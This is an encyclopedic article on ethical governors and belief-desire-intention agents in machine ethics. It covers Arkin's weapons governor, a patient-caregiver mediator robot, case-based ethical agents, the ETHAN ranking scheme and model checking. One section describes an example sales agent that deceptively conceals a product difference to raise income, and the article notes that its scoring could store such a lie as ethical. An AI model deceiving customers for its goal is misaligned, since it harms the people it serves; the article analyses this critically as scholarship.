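# Ethical governors and ethical reasoning in belief-desire-intention agents

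## BDI agents, explicit machine ethics and model checking

A belief-desire-intention agent, or BDI agent, is a computer program that chooses its actions by consulting explicit records of what it takes to be true, what it is meant to achieve and what it has committed to doing. Engineers have used such programs to make decisions in robots, unmanned aircraft, satellites and air-traffic systems. Since about 2009, some computer scientists have also used them for machine ethics, the attempt to make computers reason about right and wrong. Often the ethical reasoning sits in a separate component, an ethical governor, which checks the actions that the rest of the system proposes and blocks, ranks or replaces them. BDI agents appeal to these researchers largely because their behaviour can be formally proved. In good cases, researchers can prove that the agent always picks the available plan that a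 stated policy ranks as most ethical. *Formal Raising* (2026), a proposal for checking an AI system's ethics throughout its development, still builds on that result.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The idea behind BDI agents comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in 1987 that intentions play a distinct role in practical reasoning that no combination of beliefs and desires can fill. Someone who has decided to take the train, for example, does not keep reconsidering that decision and can plan the rest of the day around it. The computer scientists Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff turned this idea into a formal logic in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI Architecture* (1991), which gave intention equal status with belief and desire.

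Rao and Georgeff made their engineering argument a little later, in *BDI Agents* (1995), using the example of a system that sequences aircraft landing at an airport. The system receives wind readings only from some aircraft, at some places and times, so it has to store a picture of the world and keep updating it. This stored picture makes up its beliefs. Its desires are objectives that it may not be able to meet all at once, such as landing one flight at 19:00 and another at 19:01 while getting the most out of the runway.

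The need for intentions is less obvious. The wind can change while the system is still calculating, or while the aircraft are carrying out its instructions. Classical decision theory requires a new calculation after every change, but the wind may have changed again before that calculation ends. An ordinary computer program has the opposite fault and runs to completion whatever happens. Rao and Georgeff's solution was to store the chosen course of action separately, as an intention, and to reconsider it only under set conditions. In OASIS, their air-traffic system, which was then on trial at Sydney airport, a change in the wind alone did not make the sequencing agent reconsider the landing order. It kept to that order until it believed that all the aircraft had landed, or that the next one could no longer make its slot.

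The terms "belief", "desire" and "intention" do not imply that an agent has a mind. For Rao and Georgeff, a belief can be a variable, a database or a set of logical expressions. They conceded that no computer could run their full logic as it stood, because the proofs it required were not computable. Working systems therefore simplify the logic and, as Rao (1996) observed, treat the three attitudes as data structures. They hold plain facts about the present and follow plans that a programmer has written in advance, rather than inventing their own courses of action. Each plan has a trigger (the event or goal that calls for it), a guard (a condition that must hold before the agent may use it) and a body (the steps to carry out).

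A small example, expanded from a two-rule agent in Louise Dennis's lecture slides *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, shows how the parts work together. A robot patrols a hospital corridor by following a painted path. Its only goal is to keep patrolling, so the goal persists. Its sensors can supply two percepts, "obstacle" and "path", and its programmer has written three plans.

| Plan | Trigger | Guard | Body |
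|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow | goal to patrol | believes there is a path, and does not believe there is an obstacle | drive one metre along the path |
| 2. Stop | goal to patrol | believes there is an obstacle | stop |
| 3. Search | goal to patrol | believes neither | turn and scan for the path |

The agent repeats the same cycle. Its sensors detect only the path, so it updates its beliefs by adding "path". It then looks for a plan whose trigger matches its goal and whose guard holds. Only plan 1 qualifies, so the agent adopts it as its intention, executes its body and drives a metre. If a visitor then steps out, the next percepts are "path" and "obstacle", so the guard of plan 1 fails, the guard of plan 2 holds, and the robot stops. When the visitor leaves, the agent drops the belief "obstacle" and plan 1 applies again. Real agent languages use the same cycle but add messages from other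 agents, several intentions at once, and plan bodies with many steps, some of which set new goals.

### Implicit and explicit ethics

The patrol robot stops for people, which already makes it ethical in one sense. Most of this field distinguishes between such senses using the philosopher James Moor's terms. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) calls anything whose actions have ethical consequences an ethical impact agent, even a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design. Examples are a cash machine that must pay out the right amount and a cockpit device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. An explicit ethical agent applies general principles to varied situations and resolves conflicts between them. A full ethical agent also has the features we attribute to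 ourselves, such as consciousness and free will.

The patrol robot is an implicit ethical agent under this scheme. Its programmer thought about collisions and wrote plan 2, but nothing in the program represents harm. If the robot were carrying urgent medicine and compared its plans using a ranking that treats injuring someone as worse than arriving late, it would be an explicit ethical agent, at least in a small way. Moor admits that the difference may sometimes be only a matter of degree. The example supports this, since a programmer could get the same behaviour by writing the guards differently.

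In *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, Dennis and Slavkovik prefer implicit ethical agents to explicit ones wherever implicit agents are sufficient, because developers can evaluate the moral choices while building the machine. Explicit reasoning is justified when the setting is too unpredictable or complicated for anyone to settle those choices beforehand.

Researchers in this field do not propose blaming robots for unethical behaviour. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) argues that explicitly ethical systems are not full moral agents, so whoever develops or deploys them must make sure that their reasoning is ethical. Moor would hold a faulty robot responsible only in the causal sense, and would then repair it. Verification matters so much to these researchers because the people who remain responsible need some way of checking what they have built.

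There are two broad ways to build explicit machine ethics. In top-down design, the programmers choose an ethical theory or a set of rules and implement it. In bottom-up design, the machine learns from examples or feedback. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes a bottom-up system that received pairs of actions, one more ethical than the other, with scores for features such as harm and respect for autonomy, and extracted a general rule of preference from them. There are also hybrids, which might learn how good or bad various outcomes are and then feed those values into a fixed theory.

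Most of the BDI work is top-down, so it has to translate abstract ethical guidelines into terms a machine can use. The machine needs one narrow, definite reading of "harm", for example, that it can connect to sensor data. Charisi and colleagues think that some meaning is bound to be lost in this translation. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, adds that designers must decide in advance which rules to include, so the agent may be unable to handle a situation they never imagined. Learning also depends on the designer's judgement because, as Nallur points out, someone has to define the learner's reward in terms of things the machine can observe.

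Programmers have to turn whichever ethical theory they choose into something a computer can calculate. This is easiest for utilitarianism, which judges actions by the good and bad they bring about. The program gives each outcome a number, adds up the numbers for each action and chooses the action with the highest total. The philosopher W. D. Ross held that no absolute moral theory is possible and instead proposed a set of basic duties, such as keeping promises and not injuring others. A program can rank such duties and prefer the plan whose worst violation is least serious. In Kantian theories, it matters what an agent intends and whether it uses people merely as means. Programmers express these theories as logical formulas. The program then describes each action, its effects and its purpose in logic, and vetoes any action whose description does not satisfy the formula.

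### What a governor does

An ethical governor is a component that applies an ethical test to the actions the rest of the system proposes. In the simplest version, which Nallur describes, the governor checks every plan against a fixed set of rules, and the agent may carry out only approved plans. Ronald Arkin's governor for autonomous weapons, the first well-known example, worked broadly in this way. Other governors rank the available plans instead of approving or rejecting each one. This helps when every plan breaks some rule, because a governor that can only veto would then leave the agent with no permitted action.

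Another weakness of a veto is that it cannot add to the actions the planner proposes. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, found that most of the systems they surveyed only reacted to proposals. If the patrol robot's planner proposes only "continue" and "stop", a governor that can only veto cannot make the robot help a patient who has fallen. The governor must also be able to propose actions itself or have the planner generate more.

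Researchers also disagree about how much of a machine's decision-making should involve ethical reasoning. Dennis distinguishes constraint-based systems, in which an ethical subsystem restrains or guides the rest, from global systems, in which every decision is an ethical decision. The case for constraint-based systems is partly practical, since most everyday choices, such as whether to answer the front door, involve no ethical conflict, and developers can test or verify routine behaviour ahead of time. Some of these systems use ethical reasoning only when something unusual happens and none of the ordinary plans will work. I think the weak point of any such design is that the ethical reasoning never starts if the program fails to detect that a situation is unusual.

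All these designs rely on someone or something to supply the ethically relevant facts. A governor that ranks "may injure a person" above "may damage property" is of little use unless another component can work out which plans may injure a person. Dennis and Slavkovik note that machine ethics researchers generally assume this information is available but seldom state the assumption.

### Model checking

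Model checking is one way to check whether a governor, or the agent around it, does what its designers meant. Testing covers only the situations that somebody thought to try, whereas model checking automatically searches every situation that a model of the system allows. It needs a model, which defines all the possible runs of the system, and a property, a statement in logic that every run should satisfy. If the software finds a run that breaks the property, it returns that run step by step as a counterexample, so that the programmer can see what went wrong. If it finishes without finding one, the property holds for the model. A run can go on forever, but the search still ends as long as the system has only finitely many states.

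The properties usually involve time, and two operators do most of the work. "Always", written □, means at every moment from now on. "Eventually", written ◇, means at some moment, now or later. For the patrol robot one might want:

□(B obstacle → ◇ A stop)

Here B stands for "the agent believes" and A for "the agent performs the action". The formula reads: it is always the case that if the agent believes there is an obstacle, then eventually it stops. ("Eventually" sets no deadline, so a careful engineer would want something stricter.)

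To check this, the model checker makes no assumptions about corridors or visitors. It feeds the agent every combination of percepts in every cycle: neither, path only, obstacle only, or both. With the three plans above, the property holds. Suppose instead that the programmer forgot the second half of plan 1's guard, so that the plan requires only a path, and that the agent takes the first plan that fits. The agent still behaves correctly for three of the four combinations, but the fourth gives a counterexample. When the sensors detect both a path and an obstacle in every cycle, the agent keeps choosing plan 1 and trying to drive on, and never stops. A tester who had tried obstacles only where there was no path would have missed this error.

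Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) made this the basis of a general method in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*. Where they can, they check the agent's actual program code, with a tool called AJPF. They deliberately aim to prove less than the traditional safety property □¬bad, that nothing bad ever happens. No one can prove that about a robot in a real building, because no one has a complete model of the building. They instead prove □B¬bad, that the agent never believes something bad is happening, and more generally that it never deliberately chooses an option it believes to be unsafe.

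In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster use a comparison with people to defend verifying an agent's choices rather than their outcomes. We call a pilot safe who takes in all the available information and competently makes the safest choice, even if something unforeseeable then goes wrong. In their satellite example, they could prove that whenever the satellite believes it has left its path, it eventually forms the intention to return. They could not prove that it always stays on the path, since a broken fuel line might knock it off.

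I find the comparison reasonable as far as it goes, but it leaves a large gap.

A patrol robot whose obstacle sensor has failed still satisfies the formula above, because it never forms the belief "obstacle". Fisher and colleagues therefore separate whether the agent chooses correctly given its beliefs, which model checking can settle, from how accurate those beliefs are, which needs other methods.

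The agent's explicit beliefs and plans make the first half feasible. The agent usually acts on whether a sensor reading has crossed some threshold, which is either true or false, rather than on the exact value. Its decisions therefore range over a manageable number of cases, though that number still grows quickly as percepts multiply. The property being checked can also refer to "obstacle" because the program contains a belief with that name. A neural network typically works on continuous numbers, and its reasons for a given output are opaque, so it is hard even to state the property to check. Dennis and Fisher (2024) accept that formal verification of purely learned ethics may not be feasible for now, and that testing may have to do instead.

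Designers usually compromise by dividing the work between a BDI agent and machine learning. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2022), Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell have a BDI agent make a nuclear inspection robot's high-level decisions and use neural networks for narrower functions such as recognising what the camera sees. But machine learning is also being applied to the agent's own reasoning. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) surveyed 98 papers that combine the two techniques, 50 of which used large language models. Most of the work concerned representing beliefs and planning actions. According to the survey, black-box models leave almost no room for verification. If a language model chooses the plan, a proof about the remaining symbolic code does not cover that choice.

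## The first ethical governor and the first ethical BDI agents, 2007 to 2012

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed the first ethical governor for armed military robots, with funding from the US Army Research Office. The governor sat between the robot's weapons and a controller that combined fast reactions to sensor data with slower planning. Arkin's robot was not a BDI agent, but many later BDI systems have kept this arrangement. In the same years, Vincent Wiegel in the Netherlands, and Ali Reza Honarvar and Nasser Ghasem-Aghaee in Iran, tried putting the ethics inside a BDI agent.

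### Arkin's governor for armed robots

The name comes from James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine running within safe limits. Arkin set out the design in a 117-page report in 2007, and a prototype followed in 2009. Arkin also wanted to build ethical limits into the robot's ordinary behaviours, so that it would seldom propose an unlawful attack. An "ethical adaptor" would use something like guilt to change the robot's conduct after it had done wrong, and a "responsibility advisor" would tell human operators what they were answerable for. Arkin called these first steps "very preliminary" in the report's conclusions, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008).

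The governor runs when the controller proposes to fire. For each possible target, the robot's perception system supplies a class, such as "combatant", and a number for how certain it is. Each class has a threshold, fixed before the mission, and only a target above the threshold counts as identified. An evidence generator combines this information with the proposed action, the mission's boundaries and any outside intelligence, and turns it all into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". These statements go into a shared memory, which the governor recomputes every time the controller proposes an action.

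Next the governor fetches its rules, which Arkin calls constraints. Each rule is either a prohibition or an obligation. It carries a note of its origin, a description for human readers, a switch that makes it active or inactive for the mission, and a logical condition. The prohibition on attacking cultural property, for example, applies when this is true:

TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

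"Discriminated" means identified with enough certainty. The design keeps prohibitions from the laws of war in a long-term store, and nobody can change them without special two-key permission. It keeps the rules of engagement, the orders on when a force may or must attack during a particular mission, in a short-term store.

Suppose F₁ to Fₘ are the conditions of the active prohibitions and O₁ to Oₙ those of the active obligations. The governor lets the robot fire only if

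¬(F₁ ∨ … ∨ Fₘ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₙ) ∧ P

where P means that there is a proportionate way to carry out the attack. So no prohibition may apply, at least one obligation must apply, and the harm must be acceptable. The middle condition is easy to overlook. It is not enough that no law forbids the attack, because some order must positively require it. A robot with no active obligations never fires, and no obligation, however urgent, can outweigh a prohibition.

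To settle P, the governor searches through weapons and the positions from which the robot could release them. It begins with the most effective weapon and considers every position from which that weapon would destroy the target. It discards any position that would break a prohibition, estimates the deaths and damage from each of the others, and keeps the least harmful. Then it checks a table of how much collateral damage, from none to high, is justified by the target's military importance, from 1 to 5. A target of importance 1 justifies no collateral damage, one of importance 2 justifies a low level, and one of importance 5 justifies even a high level. If the estimated harm exceeds the justified level, the governor moves on to a less effective weapon, and if it runs out of weapons it blocks the attack. The values in the table and the figures for the weapons were hypothetical.

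To block a command to fire, a last component, the lethality permitter, replaces it with something harmless, and the robot continues its mission. The governor also reports which rule prevented the robot from firing, so that the planner or a human commander can look for an alternative.

Arkin's team ran the prototype on a simulated drone. They instructed the drone's controller to attack every enemy target it identified, so that all restraint had to come from the governor. In one scenario, the drone finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, so the prohibition applies and the governor blocks the attack.

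In a second, harder scenario, an enemy convoy has a hospital on one side, a crowded apartment building on another and a taxi with people in it to the south. No prohibition covers the convoy itself, and the rules of engagement require attacks on enemy convoys, so the decision depends on proportionality. The governor rejects the positions from which a 500-pound bomb would damage the hospital or the apartments. It then finds a position that spares both buildings and permits the attack, though the bomb may kill the people in the taxi.

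This result exposes a gap in the procedure, which never compares weapons. The governor's search ends at the first weapon that has an acceptable release position, so it minimises civilian harm only for that weapon. In the team's figures, the bomb was 90% effective against a small convoy and endangered civilians within 2,000 feet, while a Hellfire missile was 20% effective and endangered them within 20 feet. Someone could defend either choice, since the missile might have spared the taxi but would probably have missed the convoy.

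### A governor for patients and caregivers

Arkin always meant the architecture to be general, according to a 2017 Robohub interview, and its second application was in health care rather than combat. People with Parkinson's disease often lose control of their facial muscles, so a patient who is embarrassed or upset may show a blank face. The caregiver may then misread the patient, which harms their relationship. In *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, Shim and Arkin (2017) proposed a robot that watches patient and caregiver talk and intervenes when either one's dignity is at risk.

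The military governor only decided whether to permit an attack. A mediator needs a range of things to say and do, so Shim and Arkin replaced the constraints with if-then rules, each linked to a set of responses. They took six rules from clinical manuals.

| Rule | What sets it off | What the robot may do |
|---|---|---|
| Yelling | the patient's voice stays well above its own average for a set time | suggest calming down, with a lowering gesture |
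| Foul language | speech recognition counts too many offensive words | the same |
| Interrupting | the patient talks over the caregiver, beyond an "uh-huh" or "I see" | the same |
| Withdrawal | the patient is silent for too long | ask whether the patient feels bad, or tell a joke |
| Leaving | the seat sensor registers nobody for a set time | ask the patient to come back, and point to the therapy area |
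| Danger | the situation matches a risk noted in advance, for example from the patient's medical history | call the situation unsafe and ask both people to stop |

If several rules fire at once, the robot follows an order of priority that puts safety first and picks at random between rules of equal rank. It speaks only one line at a time but can combine compatible gestures. It also keeps a short history so that it does not repeat a response that just failed.

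The rules were meant to protect the dignity of both the patient and the caregiver, but five of the six respond only to the patient's behavior, and none responds to a caregiver who shouts. The choice of manuals may partly explain this, since the main source for the rules on anger was a guide to outpatient treatment for substance abuse. Shim and Arkin revised the rules after an occupational therapist with expertise in Parkinson's disease reviewed them and warned that the robot's responses should not blame patients.

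They later put the governor on a humanoid robot. According to *Machine Ethics*, by Winfield, Michael and colleagues, the robot could sense how loudly the patient spoke, when the patient stood up to leave and when the other person asked the patient to take a medicine. The team staged four scenarios: yelling, silence, leaving and danger. In the danger scenario, the robot might warn that the patient's records showed an earlier reaction to the medicine.

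In *Intervening Ethical Governor*, Shim describes showing videos of these scenarios to people aged 60 or older and interviewing them. Torres (2017), in *Could your next doctor's appointment be mediated by a robot?*, reported that there were nine participants. They liked the safety warnings, but they disliked the robot's commanding, critical tone, worried about privacy and wondered whether both parties would have agreed to its presence. One said that if the robot "told me to 'please calm down,' I'd smack him". So the revision had not resolved the therapist's worry about blame. Nine people's opinions of a video are useful for improving the script, but they cannot show whether such a robot would protect anyone's dignity in a real clinic.

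### Ethics inside a BDI agent

In *SophoLab*, a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, Wiegel (2007) used a method called "experimental computational philosophy", which meant writing moral theories into software agents and running the agents to see how the theories worked. The agents combined the BDI model with a logic of obligation, knowledge and action. Wiegel built them more to study the theories than for practical use. In one of the propositions printed with the thesis, Wiegel jokingly predicts that attempts to build virtuous agents will produce the first victims of artificial identity crisis.

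Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee wanted an agent that learned its ethics from experience. They called it the casuist BDI agent, after casuistry, the tradition of judging a new moral case by comparing it with earlier ones rather than deducing from general principles. The corresponding technique in artificial intelligence, case-based reasoning, solves a problem by finding a similar one in memory and adapting its solution.

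In a companion paper, Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee (2009) set out the procedure. The agent searches its memory for a case similar to its current situation, beliefs, desires and intentions. If its action in that case turned out to be ethical, it repeats the action. If it finds no similar case, or if the old action turned out to be unethical, it works out a new action from its goals. Afterwards an evaluator scores what the agent did, and the agent stores the situation, the action and the score as a new case.

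Their example is a program that sells goods and has one goal, to increase its income. A customer wants an item with features a, b and c, and the shop has only one with a, b and d. The program remembers no similar sale, so it reasons from its goal, conceals the difference and sells the item. The customer then sends feedback on a scale from 0 to 1. The pleasure was average (0.6) and lasted an average time (0.6), while the displeasure was high (0.8) but lasted only a short time (0.4). For each person affected, the evaluator multiplies pleasure by its duration and subtracts displeasure multiplied by its duration:

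(0.6 × 0.6) − (0.8 × 0.4) = 0.36 − 0.32 = 0.04

Anything below 0.2 counts as "full unethical". The program files the case and will not conceal such details in a similar sale again.

The program reaches the right verdict for a strange reason. The score is above zero, so by this arithmetic the deceived customer came out slightly ahead. An honest sale that left the customer indifferent would score 0, lower than the deception. Worse, a customer who never discovered the deception might report great and lasting pleasure, and the program would then store the trick as fully ethical and use it again. Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee list two further factors, the agent's responsibility for the action and how voluntary it was, but leave both out of this calculation. Including them would not expose an undetected lie if the rest of the score still came from the customer's feelings.

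Another difficulty is that all the agent's ethics are in its memory. When the memory has nothing suitable, the agent falls back on its goals, which in the shop means income, so it has to wrong somebody before it can learn not to. Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee partly address this by letting the agent gather its cases in a simulated shop and then using them to build or judge a working one. Even in the simulation, though, the buyers are real people giving real feedback. The two researchers offer the shop as their only worked example, report no experiment, and call the system "preliminary and imperfect".

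### Objections to the governor, and Arkin's replies

Just as the casuist agent fails when its memory is poor, a governor with good rules fails when its evidence is false. Suppose a drone's perception system classes a wedding party as combatants with high certainty. The evidence generator then records an identified enemy target, and the governor can permit a deadly attack on the guests even if every later step works correctly. The threshold protects only against mistakes the system is unsure about. Arkin acknowledged this dependence on perception from the start, calling it "a major assumption" that robots could tell targets apart accurately in the fog of war. The simulations did not test this assumption because the scenarios supplied correct identifications. Winfield and colleagues note that nobody tried this governor on real robots, and that even in controlled surroundings it is hard for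 a machine to detect that a person is at risk and identify the risk.

Arkin replies by comparing the robot with a soldier. People also misidentify targets, and Arkin expects that future robots may do better, partly because a robot has no need to protect itself and can hold its fire when it is unsure. A passage from Arkin in lecture slides at Tufts University makes clear that he never required perfection. In 2015 he answered campaigners' calls for a ban on autonomous weapons by arguing that a ban was premature because such robots could reduce civilian casualties. Human performance is a reasonable standard, but Arkin's argument is still a forecast. Supporting it would require error rates for robots and soldiers in comparable situations, which simulations that assume correct identification cannot provide.

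Another objection is that filtering actions through rules is not moral judgement. The cemetery scenario gives this some support. The governor stops the attack because the soldiers are in a cemetery, regardless of whether they are burying someone, so the prohibition would not apply if the mourners moved to an ordinary field inside the kill zone. The law also sometimes requires judgement. Deciding whether the expected civilian deaths are excessive is notoriously difficult for commanders, and the prototype used a table with twenty cells to decide this.

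In a paper for the United Nations, Arkin describes autonomy as the delegation of decisions to a machine that a human has programmed in advance. He did not claim that the robot judges for itself. A person still gives the robot its mission, as a person does for a soldier. Operators can also override the governor. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that a message would then go to military lawyers for review, which might discourage illegal attacks. On this account, the people who write the rules and set the mission make the moral judgement. That answers the philosophical complaint fairly well, but it makes the quality of the rules more important.

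Winfield and colleagues defend ethical robots in general against a related charge, that they are merely "safety plus" machines. They argue that stopping a distracted child from walking into a hole keeps the child safe, but is also a moral act because of the intention behind it. They concede that robots have no intentions, but say that their designers do and that the robots carry those intentions out. They claim only that such a robot can attend to one kind of moral consideration, a description they take from a moral philosopher who commented on some of these robots. Arkin has since looked beyond a single set of rules. *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) describes a three-year project on how a robot might reconcile the different answers that ethical theories give.

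Even Arkin, who designed the governor, did not know whether any armed force would adopt it. He told Hyman that researchers hand in such a project and get little or no feedback. In 2024 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a programme called ASIMOV to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military use of autonomy is and how ready a system is to handle that difficulty. Arkin's table needed measurements much like these, but he had to use invented ones.

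Arkin's governor chooses the weapon and the release position and can ask for a new plan, and the Parkinson's governor starts interventions of its own. The remaining objection, that a governor only restrains, is therefore not quite fair. But if the rules forbid every attack, Arkin's governor lets the drone fly on, which is usually the right default for a weapon. Many other machines have no harmless default, and from 2013 BDI researchers let such agents rank their forbidden options and choose the least bad.

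## Choosing the least unethical plan, 2013 to 2016

*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, introduced ETHAN in 2013, a programming language for BDI agents that may have only bad options, and used it to program unmanned aircraft. Arkin's governor blocks any attack that breaks a prohibition, whereas an ETHAN agent may break an ethical rule if no available option is more ethical.

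The team was thinking about certification. Authorities that certify a manned aircraft assume that the pilot will not use it to commit murder, and will break the Rules of the Air, aviation's equivalent of the highway code, when a life depends on it. They cannot assume this about a computer, but engineers can read its program and perhaps prove that it never does anything dangerous when it has a safer option.

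### When the ordinary plans run out

Dennis and colleagues built ETHAN by extending GWENDOLEN, an existing BDI language. A GWENDOLEN agent stores each intention as a stack of steps and by default takes the top step from each stack in turn. ETHAN treats the agent's ordinary, pre-written plans as ethical, on the assumption that developers have already verified them against the Rules of the Air.

Fisher and colleagues had done some of that work for a small subset of the rules. They proved, for instance, that their agent believes it is heading right whenever it believes another aircraft is approaching head-on:

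□(B objectIsApproaching → B direction(right))

They also proved that whenever the agent believes it is taxiing, it believes it has clearance. They found that checks like these can expose inconsistencies in the rules themselves.

An ETHAN agent turns to ethics only when it has no ordinary plan for its goal, or when it has tried its plans and they have not worked. To detect the second case, it records every plan it uses for a goal and does not use that plan again for the same goal. Once it runs out of plans, it proceeds as follows:

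1. It sends an outside planner its current goal and a list of the ethical concerns that matter in the present situation.
2. The planner returns new plans, each labelled with the concerns it may violate.
3. The agent compares the labels using its own ranking of the concerns and adopts the most ethical plan.
4. If that plan fails too, the agent crosses it off and takes the next best.

The planner receives the list of concerns without their ranks. The team considered sending the ranks too and letting the planner pick the best plan, but preferred to keep the agent's ethical policy private. The choice is also easier to verify when the agent makes it, because planning software is hard to verify. The prototype had no real planner. Instead, the team wrote a stand-in for each scenario, with the routes and their labels already filled in.

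An ETHAN agent always tries legal plans first, which makes it more rigid than the pilot the authorities have in mind. The pilot can break the rule as soon as the prescribed manoeuvre looks hopeless, but the agent can break it only after trying the manoeuvre and failing.

### Concerns, contexts and ranks

"Do not harm people" applies everywhere, but the agent also needs to know what would violate it here and now. Moving ten metres to the left could run somebody over when the aircraft is on the ground and is usually harmless in the air. Dennis and colleagues therefore distinguish formal concerns, which are abstract, from substantive concerns, which apply in one context. In the prototype each phase of flight, such as taxiing or landing, is a context. A substantive concern has the form

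E(c, φ, i)

where c is the context, φ is the outcome that would breach a formal concern there, and i is a whole number giving its gravity. Higher numbers are worse. The team's formal policy ranks damage to property as the least serious violation, followed by damage to the aircraft itself, harm to animals and harm to people.

The agent can be in only one context at a time, and the designer must know all the contexts beforehand. If contexts could overlap, one might rank φ₂ above φ₁ and another might rank φ₃ above φ₁, and an agent in both could not tell from these rankings whether φ₂ or φ₃ was worse. Dennis returned to the subject of changing contexts in 2021.

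To compare two plans, the agent starts at the gravest rank and counts how many concerns of that rank each plan may violate. The plan with fewer is more ethical. If the numbers are equal, the agent moves down a rank and counts again. Writing nₖ(p) for the number of rank-k concerns that plan p may violate, p is more ethical than q when

nₖ(p) < nₖ(q) at the highest rank k where the two numbers differ.

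If the plans do not differ anywhere, they are equally ethical. This is called a lexicographic ordering because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing later letters only when the earlier ones match.

The first clause of the definition printed in 2013 contains an error. It makes plan 1 more ethical than plan 2 if plan 2 violates a concern graver than every concern that plan 2 violates. No plan can meet this condition, because no concern is graver than itself. The last "plan 2" should be "plan 1". Dennis confirms this reading in the lecture slides *Verifiable Machine Ethics* by comparing the worst concern that each plan violates. The error is harmless because the second clause already covers every case that the first was meant to cover.

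The second clause has a separate problem when a plan violates two concerns of equal rank. It requires "exactly one" matching concern in the other plan, but it should require equal numbers. If one plan violates two concerns of rank 2, and another violates one of rank 2 and one of rank 1, the clause, read literally, makes each plan more ethical than the other. None of the team's three scenarios contains such a plan.

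### Three emergencies in the air

Dennis and colleagues based their scenarios on discussions with a retired Royal Air Force fast-jet navigator and a private pilot. In the first scenario, an unmanned aircraft is lining up for take-off when its brakes fail. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, there are runway lights on both sides, and an airport worker has strayed onto the ground to the right. The planner offers three routes.

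| Route | Concerns it may violate | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | damage to own aircraft; collision with airport hardware | 1, 2 |
| Turn right | damage to own aircraft; collision with people | 1, 3 |
| Go straight on | collision with a manned aircraft | 4 |

Going straight on violates only one concern, fewer than either turn, but that concern has rank 4, which is more serious than anything either turn risks. The worst risk of turning right has rank 3 and the worst risk of turning left has rank 2, so the aircraft turns left.

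The program listing for this scenario gives the ranks in reverse, from 4 for the agent's own aircraft down to 1 for the manned one. By definition, higher numbers are worse, so an agent with these ranks would fly straight on into the manned aircraft. The team reports that its agent turned left, so the listing is probably a misprint or left over from an earlier numbering. The listing for the next scenario has the ranks in the right order. A proof that the agent follows its policy would not catch this mistake, because it would succeed even with the ranks reversed.

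In the second scenario, an unknown aircraft approaches head-on. The agent turns right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the intruder keeps coming. The agent has no other ordinary plan, so it calls the planner, which returns three. Turning left would break the turn-right rule (rank 2). An emergency landing might break the rule against flying below 500 feet (rank 2) and risk hitting objects on the ground (rank 3) or another aircraft (rank 4). Returning to base also risks hitting an aircraft (rank 4). The agent turns left, the intruder matches its turn, and the agent then returns to base, which works.

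The third scenario begins with a low-fuel warning and no safe place to land. Landing in a field with overhead power lines risks damaging critical infrastructure (rank 4), objects on the ground (3) and the aircraft itself (1), and breaking the low-flying rule (2). Landing in a field with people in it risks harming them (5) and breaking the low-flying rule (2). Landing on an empty public road risks damaging critical infrastructure (4) and breaking the low-flying rule (2). The road and the field with power lines tie at rank 4, but landing on the road risks nothing at rank 3, so the agent lands there.

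A simpler program might add up the ranks. It would also choose the road, with a total of 6. But if the road were closed, it would pick the field with people (total 7) over the power lines (total 10). ETHAN would pick the power lines, because no sum of lesser violations can outweigh the risk to people.

### Is the ordering a good one?

Refusing to trade harm to people against damage to power lines is easy to defend, but the same refusal is harder to defend for lower-ranked concerns. The formal policy ranks animals above both property and the aircraft. If the ranks for landing follow the same order, a route that might hit one rabbit counts as worse than a route that would wreck the aircraft and a hangar.

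As Dennis and colleagues acknowledge, the agent also ignores how badly a plan would violate a concern. A plan either carries the label "may collide with people" or does not, so bruising one person and killing fifty count the same. The agent ignores likelihood too. Suppose that in the brake-failure case the left turn were blocked, the manned aircraft were almost clear of the runway, and the worker were standing directly in the path to the right. Going straight on might carry a 1% risk of a collision and turning right a 90% risk. The agent would still turn right, because that plan's violation is rated 3 and the violation from going straight on is rated 4. Almost any route carries some remote risk to people, so somebody also has to decide how small a risk must be for the planner to omit the label.

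A designer could reduce these problems by dividing concerns more finely, for example by ranking "likely to kill someone" above "may slightly injure someone". ETHAN allows this, though each division gives the planner more to predict. In 2018 Dennis and Fisher still considered it an open question how far such labels need to record severity and uncertainty. Fisher and colleagues had already named probability as their main topic for future work in 2013, when they wanted to prove that an agent never picks an option it believes is more likely to end badly than the others.

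In the case of the blocked left turn, the agent steers towards a person who was in no danger until it turned. Many people think it worse to cause a harm than to let one happen, but the policy does not make this distinction. When Dennis and Fisher restated the team's definitions in 2024, they wrote that the agent considers it unethical "to allow or cause" a breach of an ethical principle. A breach therefore counts the same whether the agent causes it by swerving or allows it by staying on course.

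The ordering also doesn't account for whether a plan will work. It ranks a harmless plan with no chance of success above a slightly harmful one that would succeed, and an agent on a collision course may not have time to try the second after the first fails. In *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022) let a designer insert the agent's own goals into the ranking at a chosen level. They call this level the agent's degree of morality, with higher-ranked goals making the agent less moral. For example, a designer could rank landing safely above obeying minor traffic rules but below avoiding harm to people.

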